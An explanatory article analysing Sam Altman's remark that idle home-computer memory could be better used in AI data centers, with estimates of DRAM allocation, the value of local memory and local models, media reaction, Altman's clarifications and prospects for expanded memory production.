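Very little of the memory already in people's homes could be used in an AI data center. Many laptops have it soldered to the main board, and ordinary desktop modules do not work in servers built for RDIMMs. HBM needs chips of a different design, so nobody can make it from old modules. The argument therefore matters mainly for future chips.

TrendForce estimates that HBM and server modules will take 51% of DRAM output in 2026, measured in bits. Personal computers share the rest with phones, cars, televisions and other products, so they get far less than 49%. If manufacturers sell about 250 million personal computers a year with an average of 16 to 24 GB each, those computers need 32 to 48 billion gigabits. The industry was making about 34 billion gigabits a month in the third quarter, so personal computers would take roughly 8 to 12% of a year's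 output at that rate.

The table assumes a share of 10%. The two right-hand columns are alternatives, because a factory can use a given wafer for server modules or HBM, but not both.

| Share of new PC memory moved | Increase in all data center memory, if it becomes server modules | Increase in HBM, if it becomes HBM |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 5% | 7–9% |
| All of it | 20% | 28–37% |

Taking a quarter of the memory from new personal computers would cut the average one from 16 GB to 12, or from 24 GB to 18, and give data centers 5% more memory. Even if nobody bought another personal computer, data centers would gain less than they would from the 27% growth in server DRAM and HBM supply that TrendForce expects in 2027. The gain in HBM would be more useful to a company like OpenAI, but memory makers would also need more stacking and packaging capacity to achieve it.

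Memory makers have already moved some capacity from phones and computers to servers, without any appeal from Altman, because cloud companies pay more. But how much a buyer will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they need the memory. A student may badly need a laptop with enough memory and still be outbid by a cloud company that wants slightly more spare capacity.

### Why people keep memory they rarely use

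People buy enough memory for the most demanding thing they do. Counting busy hours misses this because it gives every hour of use the same value and idle hours none. If a video editor needs 32 GB for one hour a day, a machine with 16 GB will have to move data back and forth to its flash drive during that hour, which is much slower. The extra 16 GB is therefore worth having even if it sits idle for the other 23 hours.

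A remote service can do some of that work, but the person still needs a computer to reach it. That computer needs several gigabytes of memory for its operating system and browser, and nobody else can use that memory while the computer is off. Only the memory above that minimum can be shared.

Local models also give people privacy and independence. A lawyer can ask a model about a confidential document without sending it to another company. The model keeps working without an internet connection, and its supplier cannot withdraw it or change the terms. People could have used a slower model at home when OpenAI paused Pro sign-ups and when Grok Bot users suddenly lost their allowances.

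These benefits do not justify unlimited idle memory during a shortage. Someone who buys 256 GB for an experiment and abandons it after a week adds slightly to the scarcity. But the number of hours the memory is in use is a poor way to distinguish that purchase from the video editor's.

### The public reaction

The remark angered people who were already paying far more for memory. TechRadar's *'He can pry it from my cold, dead hands'* reported hostile comments from consumers and described OpenAI as one of the companies responsible for the shortage. Tom's Hardware joked that Altman had data centers full of memory, yet saw the 32 GB in a reader's desktop as the problem. One engineer made a tool that emails Altman about the unused memory in the user's computer.

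Moore (2026) reported in *'The people deserve to have their RAM too!'* that Elon Musk joined in the mockery. Musk's AI company, xAI, also needs large amounts of memory, so his joining in did not mean he would leave more of it for home computers.

Some coverage misreported what Altman said. *Sam Altman Is Upset At You For Hoarding RAM In Your Own Computer* (Moon, 2026) made his remarks sound like an accusation against computer owners, when he had criticized how the world divides its memory supply. The GamesRadar+ opinion article said he wanted more memory for training AI models, although the conversation was about running them. It also accused him of wanting to "steal" memory from gaming computers, which he had not proposed.

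The critics were right that the argument suits OpenAI's business. OpenAI earns money when people use models in data centers, but not when they run another company's open model at home. It also competes with computer makers for DRAM, directly or through its suppliers. This self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong, since sharing does save memory, but it is a good reason to want evidence for the 5% figure, which Altman did not provide.

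### Altman's reply

On November 4 Altman wrote on X that he favored "tons of memory" for everyone, with no limit on how much anyone installs at home. He complained that others had taken his earlier remark out of context, and said he had long argued "for the world to ramp up memory production". PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Sam Altman végre megszólalt* reproduces the post.

The missing context helps Altman only a little. He was discussing local AI and assuming a shortage, and he did not say that people should have no memory of their own. But even in context, his claim about idle DRAM applied to everybody's computers.

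He returned to the subject at an event held by the news site Semafor on November 16. GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists...* quotes him as saying that "home tinkering is great" and that people had misinterpreted the podcast remark, though "there is a true part of it". He said that in a shortage it would be optimal to share memory and keep it "working 100% of the time". He acknowledged that people might reasonably prefer to run AI at home, and that optimal use might not be the right basis for the decision.

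Bentley (2026) presented this as an apparent reversal in *Sam Altman says he reckons people should have RAM, actually*. The two positions are compatible, because Altman can want more memory for everyone and still think that sharing is the most efficient use of a fixed supply. The Semafor version is better because it allows for considerations other than efficiency. But a service that has to keep spare capacity for busy periods can't realistically aim for 100% utilization.

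### Whether more production would solve the problem

Altman's remedy of making more memory is sensible in principle, because with enough of it, nobody would have to choose between home computers and data centers. His claim that he has long argued for this is also fair, since he was interested in chip production in early 2024 and OpenAI announced a wafer target in 2025.

The memory makers can afford to expand. Altman said on the podcast that each might earn about $100 billion a year in free cash flow, the cash left after investment. That figure matches the average in TechInsights' forecast for 2026.

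TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals and says 'I want you to have so much RAM'* called Altman's solution unconvincing in its headline, and PCWPlus said his campaign had not yet produced visible results. A new memory factory takes more than three years to build, so the delay is not his fault, but his solution offers almost nothing to someone who needs a computer in 2027.

New factories may not help home users much at first, either. HBM is taking a growing share of wafers, and Samsung wants to commit most of its capacity to long-term agreements by 2030. Memory makers could therefore produce much more while shops and small computer brands still competed for whatever large customers had not reserved. Prices for ordinary buyers would fall only once supply grew faster than demand from data centers.

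The makers would also bear most of the loss if they built too much, and Altman had told Samsung's executives in Yongin that people had counted some AI demand twice. OpenAI could reduce their risk by signing a binding multi-year order and paying a deposit, but its letter of intent with Samsung requires neither.
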